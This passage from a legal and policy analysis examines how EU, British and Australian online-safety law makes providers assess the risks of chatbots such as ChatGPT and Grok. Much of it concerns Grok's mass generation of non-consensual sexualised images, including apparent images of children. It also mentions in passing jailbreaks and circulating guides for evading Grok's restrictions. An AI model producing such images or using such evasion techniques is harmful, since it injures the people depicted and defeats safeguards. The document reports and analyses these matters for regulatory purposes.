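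The broad reading needs a limit. Without one, a large company could have to assess every small product that shares a login with its search engine, and the threshold of 45 million users would lose its purpose. Recital 84 suggests that the connected system must contribute to the risks of the designated service, so common ownership would not be enough. A chatbot that supplies text to a search page contributes to the page's risks, but a translation app from the same company that users cannot reach from the page probably does not, even if both use the same model.

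Article 34(1) mentions related systems alongside "design or functioning", but its wording on use refers only to the provider's "services". A company might therefore argue that it need not assess how people misuse a related chatbot. This argument seems weak, because a chatbot that is easy to misuse usually has a design problem, such as a poor safety filter.

ChatGPT's possible related systems include its memory of earlier conversations, its advertising and the ordinary chat function. PPC Land reports that the Commission's investigative powers extend to related systems, and adds that the boundaries between these parts of ChatGPT are not fixed. Vermeulen and Lemoine, of the Brussels consultancy AWO, think there is a case for treating the chat function as a related system.

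### Whether an answer with one reader can cause a listed effect

The third premise is easiest to satisfy under points (b) to (d) of Article 34(1), which require only "actual or foreseeable negative effects". An answer can damage someone's health or privacy even if nobody else sees it. A provider therefore can't exclude private conversations simply because they are private.

Point (a) is different because it concerns the "dissemination" of illegal content. Recital 14 of the DSA explains the longer phrase "dissemination to the public" as making information available to a potentially unlimited number of people. A chatbot writes each answer for a single user, and ChatGPT has no followers or reposts to spread it. A single private answer is not dissemination in the ordinary sense of the word.

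Lorente and Gardhouse nevertheless consider the risk comparable to that of a social network. ChatGPT can produce illegal material on demand and adapt it to what the user already understands, and people continue to find "jailbreaks", which are prompts worded to get around the model's safety rules. Point (a) also omits the words "to the public", so it arguably covers content given to one user at a time. If 10,000 people separately ask a chatbot how to commit a certain fraud and all receive the same working instructions, the chatbot has spread them about as widely as a post with 10,000 readers.

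This dispute makes little difference in practice, because serious illegal outputs usually fall under another category as well. Instructions for making a bomb, for example, endanger public security, so a provider that interpreted dissemination narrowly would still have to assess them.

### Four outputs

The duty covers summaries at the top of a search results page, the clearest of the four cases. Google or Microsoft generates the text inside a designated search engine in response to a query, and the definition of a search engine allows results in any format. The Commission has already acted on this basis. In March 2024 it asked Bing about the risks of its generative AI functions, and on 17 May, after receiving no response, it issued a binding demand with a ten-day deadline, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission requests additional information from Bing in DSA context*.

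An accurate summary can also create a risk. Lorente and Gardhouse cite research in which Google users who saw an AI summary were almost half as likely to click on links to other websites as those who did not. Fewer clicks may reduce news publishers' income and so harm media pluralism, which is part of point (b). A provider that checked its summaries only for errors would miss this effect.

The duty also covers ChatGPT answers that use web search, provided the Commission's designation stands. For example, a user might ask where to vote, and ChatGPT might find the electoral authority's website but add an outdated rule about identity documents that it learned in training. OpenAI could not plausibly assess the part from the website and ignore the part from training, because the user reads both as one answer. Recital 119 of the AI Act describes this mixture of search results and existing knowledge.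 Vermeulen and Lemoine also want the assessment to examine how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources, which determines which publishers people see.

The law is unsettled on whether the duty covers a ChatGPT answer written without web search. Before the designation, MLex reported, a cross-party group of EU lawmakers asked the Commission whether search and conversation were one service or two, and whether separating them would leave gaps. The Commission didn't clearly answer either question in its short public statement. It designated "ChatGPT" without separating the functions, but based the decision on a user figure for search alone. Bassini considers it unresolved whether the Commission will apply the DSA to the search features or to the whole service.

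Lorente and Gardhouse argue that even an offline model works like a search engine, because training compresses patterns from much of the internet into the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. They cite experiments by Hernandez and colleagues (2024) suggesting that, for many facts, a fairly simple mathematical operation can approximate how a model retrieves them. They compare this to looking something up in an index. But an encyclopedia also answers questions on many subjects, and consulting one is not a search of "all websites". A model without web access cannot find a page that appeared this morning, and it often cannot identify where its information came from. Recital 119 also counts against their argument, because it includes chatbots only to the extent that they search.

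There are better arguments for coverage in how OpenAI has built ChatGPT. Users type into the same box whether or not a search follows, and ChatGPT can start one automatically. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that it searches for 46% of queries. If the duty covered only search, it would miss more than half of queries by that estimate, and OpenAI could change the scope of its own assessment by adjusting how often ChatGPT searches. Advertising also connects search with ordinary conversation. In August 2026, OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in 31 European countries, by the law firm Slaughter and May's count. PPC Land reports that OpenAI initially chose the advertisements partly by the topic of the conversation. Article 34(2) requires OpenAI to examine how it selects advertisements, so it will have to look at ordinary conversations at least for that purpose.

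The Commission's treatment of messaging apps shows that one app can contain a designated part and a part outside the strict rules, but a similar division would be much harder to apply to ChatGPT. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social networking component and not its messaging service. It designated WhatsApp for Channels, its broadcasting feature. WhatsApp users choose between following a channel and writing to a friend, and the two activities are easy to tell apart, whereas ChatGPT can move between search and conversation from one reply to the next.

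Even if OpenAI could exclude answers without search from its assessment, it would have to examine the model behind them, because that model also writes the search answers. For this reason, Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that Article 34 covers choices such as which training data to use. But harm that develops only in conversation, such as a lonely user's growing dependence on the chatbot, might go unassessed if those answers were excluded. The Commission's announcement lists mental well-being among the risks that the newly designated services must assess, and this risk would be hard to assess from search results alone. The duty probably covers answers without search, but only the Commission's published reasoning or a court judgment could settle the point.

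A public custom GPT comes closest to a traditional platform, but whether the duty covers it is also unsettled. If someone uploads extremist manifestos to a custom GPT, instructs it to recruit readers and lists it publicly, OpenAI stores the files and instructions that the user provided, and any registered user can find and use the GPT. Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that this is dissemination to the public, even if few people use it. On their analysis, a conversation shared through a private link doesn't qualify, because it appears in no public directory.

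Their conclusion fits a custom GPT better than its answers, because the public can access the GPT, but each answer is new and goes to one person. For that reason, Bassini and Palumbo question whether generated output is disseminated to the public at all. The number of people who use custom GPTs is unknown, and the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, not as a platform. OpenAI therefore has no separate duty to assess custom GPTs as a very large platform, but it must assess them if they are part of the designated ChatGPT service or a related system. There is a strong case that a custom GPT that searches the web is part of the service. For one that does not search, this is as uncertain as it is for ordinary chat, although the risk under point (a) is easier to establish because every registered user can access the GPT.

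### Chatbots outside the designation

When the Commission designated ChatGPT, no other chatbot had its own designation. Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini app, Microsoft's Copilot app, Perplexity, DeepSeek, Character.AI and the separate Grok app all lacked one. Some of their technology may still fall under the duty through another service. For instance, when Google uses a Gemini model to write search summaries, it must assess those summaries as part of Google Search. Whether it must also assess the Gemini app depends on the meaning of "related system", and a shared model alone seems a weak connection.

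Web search makes an AI assistant more likely to be designated in future. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* predicts that the makers of other AI assistants with live search will study the decision closely, because the Commission looked at what ChatGPT does rather than what OpenAI calls it. The Commission has said that it "will not hesitate to designate any platform that meets the threshold". AI Forensics' *Governing AI Search* finds that chatbots and search engines have some similarities in architecture and goals, but that AI search systems differ in that they synthesise and generate material.

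This approach works poorly for companion chatbots, which people use mainly for conversation. A companion chatbot that never searches the web is not a search engine under Article 3(j). By Lorente and Gardhouse's reasoning about custom GPTs, it might be a platform if users can publish characters for others to talk to. The provider of a chatbot with neither feature would not have to carry out an assessment under Article 34, even if 50 million Europeans confided in it every month.

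The duty does not cover smaller chatbots because, like other small services, they fall below the user threshold. One reason to keep a threshold is cost. Schaal et al. cite estimates from $150 million to €260 million a year for a single large platform, which a company with a few hundred thousand users could not pay.

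## Assessment before launch: Grok on X

A company can launch a new function the day after it finishes its yearly risk assessment, almost a year before the next assessment is due. To cover that gap, the European Parliament and Council also required providers, in Article 34(1), to carry out an ad hoc assessment before they launch "functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on systemic risks. The company can then still easily change or drop the function before it harms anyone. The main test of this duty for generative AI is X's chatbot Grok.

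### How large an impact is "critical"

The DSA does not define "critical impact". "Likely" means that a provider need not be certain, and "critical" must exclude minor changes, such as a new colour for a button. Providers have to judge the cases in between for themselves. The wording is also slightly circular, because the impact must be on risks that the provider has identified. A provider that had never considered sexual deepfakes could claim that a new image tool had no critical impact on any identified risk. Regulators have good reason to reject that reading, since it would reward a careless yearly assessment.

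Auditors have not set a threshold either. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviews the first 19 audit reports under the DSA. At least three, on AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, recommended clearer internal policies on when to start an ad hoc assessment. The auditors did not say that a particular feature should have had one, which would have required them to propose a threshold. In Albert's view, this leaves providers largely free to define the standards they will be judged by.

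TikTok Lite, a version of the TikTok app, had a programme that rewarded users for activities such as watching videos. TikTok withdrew the programme from the EU, which Albert cites as an example of what can happen when a company overlooks the ad hoc assessment. The case is a relatively easy precedent because the programme was a separate product with a name and a launch date, so it was clear when the assessment should have taken place.

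AI models are harder because they have no such clear moment. A company can retrain a model, rewrite its hidden instructions or adjust its safety filter without any visible change to the product. Ten updates that are each trivial may together make the model much more likely to produce harmful material. But a full assessment before every update would delay all of them, including those that make the model safer.

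A company could deal with this by running the same set of risky requests on every new version and starting a full assessment when the results worsen by a fixed amount. It would need to compare each version with the last one it fully assessed. If it compared each version only with the one before, small changes could add up without triggering an assessment. The DSA does not prescribe this method, but using it would give regulators something definite to check.

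"Functionalities" suggests things that a user can do, so a new model version would not qualify if it only answered the same questions more accurately. But if the old version drew obvious cartoons and the new one makes convincing photographs of real people, users can do something new, even though the interface looks the same.

A new image tool is the clearest example of a feature likely to need an ad hoc assessment, particularly if it alters photographs of real people. A tool that only turned numbers into bar charts would not need one. X could easily have foreseen the misuse, because "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary portrait into a realistic nude, had spread for years and repeatedly caused scandals, as Köver (2026) recounts in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*.

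A relaxed content setting fits the wording less well, because a company could argue that it only loosens the limits on an existing function. In August 2025 xAI, Grok's developer, introduced a "Spicy Mode" designed to produce sexual material, according to TechSpot. If a model can already make sexual images of real people, the filter is the main thing preventing the harm, and removing it may increase the risk more than a new model would. A setting like this should therefore qualify if people can use it within the designated service, unless it only makes a small correction, such as allowing medical diagrams that the filter had blocked by mistake.

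### What the image function allowed

X has used Grok since 2024 for tasks including generating text and images and adding context to users' posts, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). Users can mention the chatbot's account in a post and receive a public reply. On 29 December 2025, X gave users a feature for altering real photographs, The Independent reports. Requests as short as "put her in a bikini" or "remove her clothes" worked, according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026).

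This made the abuse much easier than with a separate nudification app. A user could find a stranger's photograph on X, ask for a sexualised version and have Grok post it where the stranger's contacts might see it.

Some of the images were cruel as well as sexual. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* describes a request to add a swastika bikini to a photograph of a Holocaust survivor. It also describes an image that put a bikini on the corpse of a woman whom a US immigration agent had killed. A filter that detected only nudity would have missed both.

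By 3 January 2026, Grok's account had posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them" (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). The post is weak evidence of what xAI knew at the time, because a chatbot can generate an apology without any knowledge of what its developers are doing. Several news outlets nevertheless treated it as an admission.

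### How many images Grok made

The best-known estimate, which covers 29 December to 9 January, comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British campaign group. It used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 images from the more than 4.6 million that Grok posted publicly on X over those 11 days, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026).

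CCDH classified 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualised, including 101 (about 0.5% of the sample) that probably showed children. It then applied these shares to the full total, which gave an estimated 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 that probably showed children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Both totals are extrapolated from the sample, so they are less precise than they look.

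Sampling error hardly affects the larger figure. If the sample was truly random, the 95% margin of error is about 30,000 images either way. The figure for children is less certain because it is based on only 101 images. The same calculation gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, so 23,000 is a central estimate, not a minimum.

Classification errors add to that. If software wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the other images as sexualised pictures of children, and no person corrected it, about 20 of the 101 would be errors. The software could also have missed real cases. The age of a person in a synthetic picture is hard to judge, and a sexualised image of a child does not always meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse material.

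Other researchers used different definitions and periods:

| Source | Period | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 29 December to 9 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65%, about 3 million |
| The New York Times | Nine days | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% of about 20,000 images |

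The New York Times (2026) called its estimate conservative. The estimate is close to CCDH's figure of almost two million for women alone. In *Grok Unleashed*, written for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud found that 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini model classified about 2% of all the images as showing someone who looked 18 or younger. That is four times the share CCDH found for children, but it includes 18-year-olds and images that were not sexual.

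Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, found roughly one non-consensual sexualised image per minute on 31 December, according to Indicator, while CCDH's estimate works out at 190 sexualised images per minute. Copyleaks looked only for non-consensual images in the posts it observed, and it described its figure as conservative. CCDH's total includes every kind of sexualised image, so it does not measure the number of victims or crimes.

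Despite these differences, all three estimates indicate that sexualised pictures made up a large share of what Grok posted, perhaps most of it. Even the lowest estimate would make the risk systemic under any plausible reading of the DSA. The estimates do not show how many people saw the images, and they leave out anything users made privately in the separate Grok app. Indicator reports that the Internet Watch Foundation found people had used that app to create sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

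### What X changed

X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January, eleven days after introducing it. This probably reduced the number of images, but it did not protect women from harassers who had subscriptions. On 14 January X announced technical measures to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. The restriction covered all users, including subscribers, according to PC Gamer's *EU investigating Grok and X over whether it made citizens 'collateral damage'*. X and xAI also said they would block users from generating such images in regions where they are illegal, Futurism reports.

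These measures came closer to the source of the problem, but they had gaps. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the separate Grok app continued to undress people in photographs after X had restricted the feature on its platform. In June, Wired journalists found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still accessible on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), which adds that guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating openly. Because Wired was looking for examples, its finding of dozens of images, though far below the estimated 3 million, does not measure how much the restrictions achieved.

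X publicly puts the responsibility mainly on users. The company told reporters that it removes illegal content, permanently suspends accounts and works with law enforcement. TechSpot reports that it also said it would treat people who use the chatbot to create such material the same as people who upload it. That is a reasonable rule for punishing users, but Article 34 also covers risks from the design of the service. Here the company's own software produced and posted the picture, unlike a deepfake that a user makes elsewhere and uploads.

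### The Commission's investigation

The European Commission opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2026. Its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists two duties that the Commission is examining. One is the general duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks from the use of Grok's functions on X. The Commission mentions the risks of illegal content, gender-based violence and serious harm to physical and mental well-being, and says that they "seem to have materialised".

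The other is the duty to carry out an ad hoc assessment of Grok's functions and send it to the Commission before deploying them. SCL and Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, both describe this as a new report that X must now produce. But the Commission asks whether X complied with a duty that applied "prior to their deployment", and a report written after the scandal could not satisfy that duty.

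The ad hoc duty may be the easier of the two to enforce. To show that X assessed the general risks badly, the Commission must judge the quality of its analysis, whereas it can simply check whether it received an ad hoc report before the launch. X could still argue that the editing feature was not likely to have a critical impact, but that would be hard to defend given what nudification apps had already done. If the case ends in a reasoned decision, other AI companies may learn roughly when a new feature requires an ad hoc report.

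On the same day, the Commission extended its December 2023 investigation of X to include the platform's planned switch to a recommender system based on Grok. The extension concerns which posts people see, not the images Grok makes. Ofcom, the British regulator, had opened a separate case about the images earlier in January.

The Commission can accept binding commitments from X, or impose temporary measures if X does not make meaningful changes. In early December 2026 the investigation was still open, and the Commission had announced no preliminary findings on Grok. It accepted corrective measures from X in July, but those concerned the €120 million fine of December 2025 for breaches of transparency rules, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026).

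Ten months without preliminary findings is not unusual under the DSA. The Commission took about nine months to issue them in the Temu case and more than two and a half years in the case on Meta's scam advertisements. But the Grok case looks simpler in some respects, because the images were public and few people dispute that sexual images of children are illegal. Political pressure may be one reason for caution. DW reports that the EU delayed opening the investigation, and Albert expects US technology companies and the Trump administration to contest any strong enforcement of the risk duties.

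### Whether Grok belonged in X's reports

X had published three yearly risk reports before the scandal. None mentioned or assessed Grok as a potential risk, according to Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026). Vergnolle, a legal scholar, examined the corporate and technical links between the chatbot and the platform and found that Grok comes in three variants. Vergnolle concludes that Grok is either part of X's own service or a related system, and that X should have assessed it in either case.

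This is persuasive for the version that replies to posts. Users reach it through X and its pictures appear as posts on X, so it would be odd to call it a separate service. The argument is less certain for the standalone app and depends on how broadly the Commission interprets "related system". Either way, X must consider pictures that people make in the app and upload to the platform, as it must with images from any other generator.

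The dates limit what the reports can prove. The third report covers July 2024 to June 2025, a period that ended six months before the editing feature appeared, so X could hardly have described the feature in it. Only an ad hoc assessment could have examined the feature in time. But Grok was already generating images on the platform during the reporting period, and X could have assessed that function. Doing so would also have given the company a starting point when it planned to add editing.

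In the third report, X (2025) wrote that it had "incorporated and followed an evaluation process" to find functions likely to have a critical impact, and that it assesses such functions before deployment and throughout their lifetime. X did not define "critical" in the report. If X applied this process to the editing feature in December 2025, it should have documents that show the result, and the Commission can demand them. X's statements about punishing users do not explain why it left Grok out of its reports.

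Vergnolle also criticises how X understood the protection of minors. The reports dealt mostly with checking users' ages and controlling children's access to the platform. These measures protect children who use X, but a child in an altered photograph may never have had an account. A company that thinks of children only as users could overlook children without accounts even when it examines a new image tool.

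An outside auditor might have noticed the omission. X's first auditor gave negative opinions on parts of the company's risk management, but for other reasons. X then hired a different firm, and Albert found that the new auditor withheld its conclusions on the duties the Commission was already investigating.

### Whether the EU needed a new ban

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate sexually explicit or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, as well as systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Vergnolle asks whether adding provisions like this is better than vigorously enforcing the rules the EU already has.

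*EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (Law Society of Ireland, 2026) summarises the three parts of the ban, on which negotiators reached a provisional deal in May. Companies may not put a system on the EU market for the purpose of making such content, or without reasonable safety measures against it. People or organisations that deploy AI systems may not use them to create it. As Köver explains, the ban therefore covers general image generators and chatbots as well as dedicated apps. Someone who removes the safeguards from an openly available model becomes responsible for the altered version.

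Vergnolle's doubt is largely justified in the case of Grok on X. The DSA already required X to assess the image function before launch and to reduce the risks. The Commission could have acted in January without any new law, and it did open a case. Even if the ban had existed earlier, officials would still have had to investigate X, hear its defence and decide whether its safeguards were good enough.

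The argument is much weaker for separate nudification apps, which are not designated services and so do not have to carry out a risk assessment under the DSA. Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* makes this distinction and suggests that the AI Act could complement the DSA. The DSA can still make such apps harder to find. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta on the day the ban began how they were preventing the spread of these apps.

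The ban also lets victims complain to the authorities or go to court without having to show that a company's yearly report was inadequate. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, slightly more than the 6% allowed under the DSA.

The ban still requires difficult judgments, because "reasonable safety measures" is about as vague as the "reasonable, proportionate and effective" mitigation that the DSA requires. AlgorithmWatch (2026) points out that it is virtually impossible to guarantee that nobody will get around a safeguard, and argues that holding providers liable for every conceivable use would cause serious problems. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and will take comments until 8 January 2027.

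Early enforcement is also uneven. Nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU on 3 December, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), though that was only one day after the ban took effect, too soon to judge the law. National authorities will handle much of the enforcement, but in late November, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

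The EU therefore had good reason to adopt the ban, but mainly for services that the DSA's risk duties do not cover. The ban also cannot replace assessment before launch, because it covers only a kind of abuse that legislators already knew about. If X added a voice-cloning tool, the nudification ban would not apply to ordinary fraud or a fake political speech, but the ad hoc duty would still require X to consider both before releasing the tool.

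## British and Australian duties

Britain and Australia also require online companies to assess risk, but their rules are based on lists of harmful material. In both countries, a company mostly has to assess how likely its service is to show people certain kinds of content, and does not have to consider society as a whole. Both also apply their rules to small services, which the DSA's user threshold excludes.

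### What British services must assess

Britain's Online Safety Act became law in October 2023. Woodhouse (2026) explains in *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing, that services must protect all users from illegal content and under-18s from harmful and age-inappropriate content. Each aim has its own risk assessment.

The illegal content assessment has been compulsory since 16 March 2025. Parliament listed "priority offences" in the Act, including terrorism, child sexual abuse, intimate image abuse, fraud and assisting suicide. For each kind of illegal content, the provider must estimate how likely users are to encounter it and how badly it could harm them. The provider must also assess whether people could use the service to commit a priority offence. It must consider who its users are, how its algorithms work and what its functions allow.

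The children's assessment, compulsory since 24 July 2025, applies to services that children are likely to use. The Act puts pornography and content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders in the most serious group, and services must prevent children from encountering it. A second group includes bullying, hate, serious violence and dangerous stunts. An open category covers any other content that presents a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children in the UK. Providers must also consider features that affect how much children use the service, such as autoplaying videos.

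Both assessments must be "suitable and sufficient". A provider must carry out a new one before any significant change to the service's design or operation. This threshold seems lower than the DSA's "critical impact", and adding a tool that lets anyone alter photographs of real people would very probably meet it.

Britain's Online Safety Act contains no general duty to assess effects on civic discourse or elections. Foreign interference is a priority offence, so the illegal content assessment could cover a hostile state's fake recording of a candidate. If a British activist made the same recording, the assessment would not cover it unless it broke another law. A chatbot that leaned slightly towards one party in every answer would break no law, so its provider would not have to assess that bias.

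### Which chatbots the Act covers

Parliament wrote the Act mainly for services on which people share content with each other and for search engines. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), published on 18 December 2025, explains how this applies to chatbots. A chatbot is outside the Act if it meets all three of these conditions:

- It lets people interact only with the chatbot and not with other users.
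- It does not search multiple websites or databases when it responds.
- It cannot generate pornographic content.

A chatbot that fails one condition falls within the Act, but the Act does not necessarily cover everything it writes, as Ofcom (2026) clarified on 3 February. The duties on illegal content and children's safety, in Part 3, cover generated output only if users share it with each other or encounter it in or through search results. Part 5 covers pornography that a service publishes itself, and requires age checks rather than the Part 3 risk assessments. According to the law firm Wiggin, Ofcom is investigating at least one companion chatbot provider, Novi Ltd, under the age-check rule.

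If a chatbot searches the web to answer a user's question about painkillers, the answer is search content and the provider must consider it. If the chatbot answers the next question from its model alone, that answer is normally outside Part 3, even if it is more dangerous. The Commission has left the equivalent question about ChatGPT open under the DSA, while Ofcom has answered it and accepted the awkward result. A company could even take a chatbot out of the Act by removing its web search, without making the product any safer.

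This gap affects many people. Eight in ten children in the UK now use AI chatbots, compared with two thirds of adults, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026).

### What government and Parliament did in 2026

The Grok scandal made the gap politically urgent. On 15 February the UK government (2026) announced an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would allow it to require chatbots outside the Act to protect users from illegal content. The amendment lets a minister extend the Act by regulations, which Parliament must approve. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) explains that ministers did not write the new duties into the bill itself because they had not yet gathered enough evidence about which measures would work.

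The House of Lords wanted to go further and voted on 18 March to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. The government preferred regulation by Ofcom. Law firms disagree about what became of the proposal. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes a new offence of this kind in the final Act. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) gives a more detailed list, which includes only offences for tools that generate child sexual abuse images or fake intimate images. The narrower account fits better with the government's position.

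The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April, added a regulation-making power to the Online Safety Act as section 216A. A minister may use it only to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI services for priority offences. The government therefore cannot use it to extend the whole children's risk assessment, which covers much lawful content, to one-to-one chatbots.

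A second law of the same date, the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, partly makes up for this. It lets ministers require providers to keep children away from particular internet services or functions, and the accompanying consultation raised the possibility of minimum ages or time limits for AI chatbots. Osborne Clarke reports that the government must put any such regulations before Parliament within 12 months, by late April 2027. Restricting access could reduce harm from lawful conversations, but it would not necessarily make companies analyse what causes the harm.

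On 8 December the government began consulting on how to use the section 216A power. According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), the proposals also cover image, video and audio generators and tools that act on a user's behalf. Providers would have to assess and reduce the risk that their service generates illegal material. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and regulations are due later that year. One-to-one chatbots will therefore remain outside these duties for at least a year after the Grok scandal.

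The regulations will also have to deal with the many offences that depend on what a person intended. For example, someone who encourages a stranger to self-harm commits a crime if they mean to encourage it, but a language model has no intention that a court could recognise. A provider will therefore need a rule for deciding when a generated answer counts as illegal.

### Ofcom's investigation of X

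Ofcom contacted X about Grok's sexualised images on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation on 12 January, two weeks before the European Commission opened its own. Ofcom is examining X as a service on which users share content. In February, it said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. It was, however, considering a separate case against xAI over age checks for pornography.

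Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the case originally covered both risk assessments and the duties to protect users. Ofcom sent X legally binding requests for information. According to Digital Policy Alert, it also announced a "behavioural audit" for February and March, in which its researchers would use Ofcom's own accounts and devices to examine X and Grok on X. Such an audit gives the regulator evidence that does not depend on the company's description of its product.

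Ofcom found that, under specific conditions, users who had not proved they were adults could still open pornography behind X's age gates. This problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X changed its system after Ofcom raised it. On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content and related complaints. It made no findings on whether X had met its duties to protect children, but said it might return to them if new information emerged.

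The narrower case still covers the main harm from Grok, because sexual images of children and non-consensual intimate images of adults are illegal content. It no longer covers whether X properly assessed the risk to children who might see such images. As of the October update, Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice telling X that it had reasonable grounds to believe the company had broken the law. It planned another update before the end of the year. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

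### Australia's risk tiers

Australia's eSafety Commissioner enforces the Online Safety Act 2021. Under the Act, industry associations draft a code for each part of the industry, and the Commissioner registers it if it gives the public enough protection. If a draft falls short, the Commissioner can write a binding standard instead. The codes and standards sort material into classes based on Australia's classification system for films and games.

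In Australia, most chatbots count as "designated internet services", a broad group that includes many websites and apps other than social networks and messaging services. The eSafety Commissioner's standard for this group has applied since 22 December 2024 and covers the worst material, such as child sexual exploitation and support for terrorism. A second set of codes covers material unsuitable for children, including pornography, self-harm material and extreme violence. The code with rules for companion chatbots took effect on 9 March 2026.

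A provider usually begins by assessing how likely its service is to produce or spread the listed material. It considers factors such as the service's purpose, functions and users, then places the service in Tier 1 (high risk), Tier 2 (moderate) or Tier 3 (low). Duties are most demanding in Tier 1 and few in Tier 3. For example, a chatbot that only helps customers track parcels should be in Tier 3, but one that plays a romantic partner and remembers intimate conversations would be hard to place there.

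The standard on the worst material has a separate category for "high impact" generative AI. It covers services that people could use to make extreme material, unless the provider's controls make that risk immaterial. These services must regularly test their models for misuse and correct the weaknesses they find, and a company with a poor safety filter cannot avoid these duties by giving itself a low risk rating.

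For companion chatbots, the second set of codes focuses on the risk that the chatbot will generate restricted material for a child. Where that risk is high, the provider needs effective safeguards, such as checking users' ages before allowing the material or preventing the chatbot from producing it. Unlike in Britain, these duties apply whether or not the chatbot searches the web or lets users share its answers. The approach is weak because the provider chooses its own risk tier, so an optimistic assessment reduces its duties. The Commissioner can examine the assessment and seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million for breaches.

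### One conversation under three sets of rules

Suppose a 14-year-old girl tells a companion chatbot that she has started to cut herself. The chatbot answers from its own model, has no search or sharing functions and refuses sexual requests.

In Britain, the provider does not currently have to assess this conversation. If the app let users publish characters for others to talk to, it would probably become a user-to-user service, and the provider would have to consider whether those characters encouraged children to self-harm. In Australia, the provider must already assess the risk that the chatbot gives self-harm material to children. In the EU, the provider probably has no duty under Article 34, because this chatbot is neither a search engine nor a platform.

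The rules also cover different things when they apply. The table compares three ways the conversation could go, assuming that Britain has adopted its planned duties and that in the EU the chatbot is part of a designated service.

| What the chatbot does | Britain (planned) | Australia | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how to cut and urges her to do it | Assess as illegal content | Assess as self-harm material | Assess |
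| Advises her to hide the injuries from her parents | Assess only if it amounts to an offence | Uncertain | Assess |
| Comforts her so constantly that she stops seeing friends | No assessment | Probably no assessment | Assess |

In the third case, the harm comes from months of conversation and from design choices such as the chatbot's memory and affectionate tone, although no single message is harmful. The DSA covers this harm because point (d) concerns effects on minors and on mental well-being, whatever the messages contain. If the girl used ChatGPT, OpenAI would have to consider all three cases from January 2027, although it is disputed whether this duty covers answers generated without search.

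### What a list gains and what it misses

With a list, a company knows what to look for. Engineers can write several thousand test conversations about self-harm, count how often the chatbot gives instructions, and repeat the test after each update. They cannot test for "negative effects on civic discourse" as directly. A list also limits the official discretion that critics of the DSA object to, and a small company can follow it without hiring social scientists.

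Even when the harms are certain, it can be unclear whether an assessment is good enough. Ofcom's *Investigation into Meta’s compliance with illegal content risk assessment duties* (2026), opened on 6 October, concerns whether Meta met its duties to assess the risks of illegal content and the risks to children. The phrase "suitable and sufficient" leaves room for much the same argument as the Commission had with Temu. The British list has also not clearly reduced harm so far. In the Communications and Digital Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), from a House of Lords hearing on 3 November, the chair cited an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the children's duties began. Nine months is a short time, and the finding does not distinguish the effects of a poor list from those of slow enforcement.

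A list of harms misses new harms, as well as harms that do not consist of bad content, such as emotional dependence or a political slant. Britain's open category for children can cover new harms, but the provider must still trace them to particular content.

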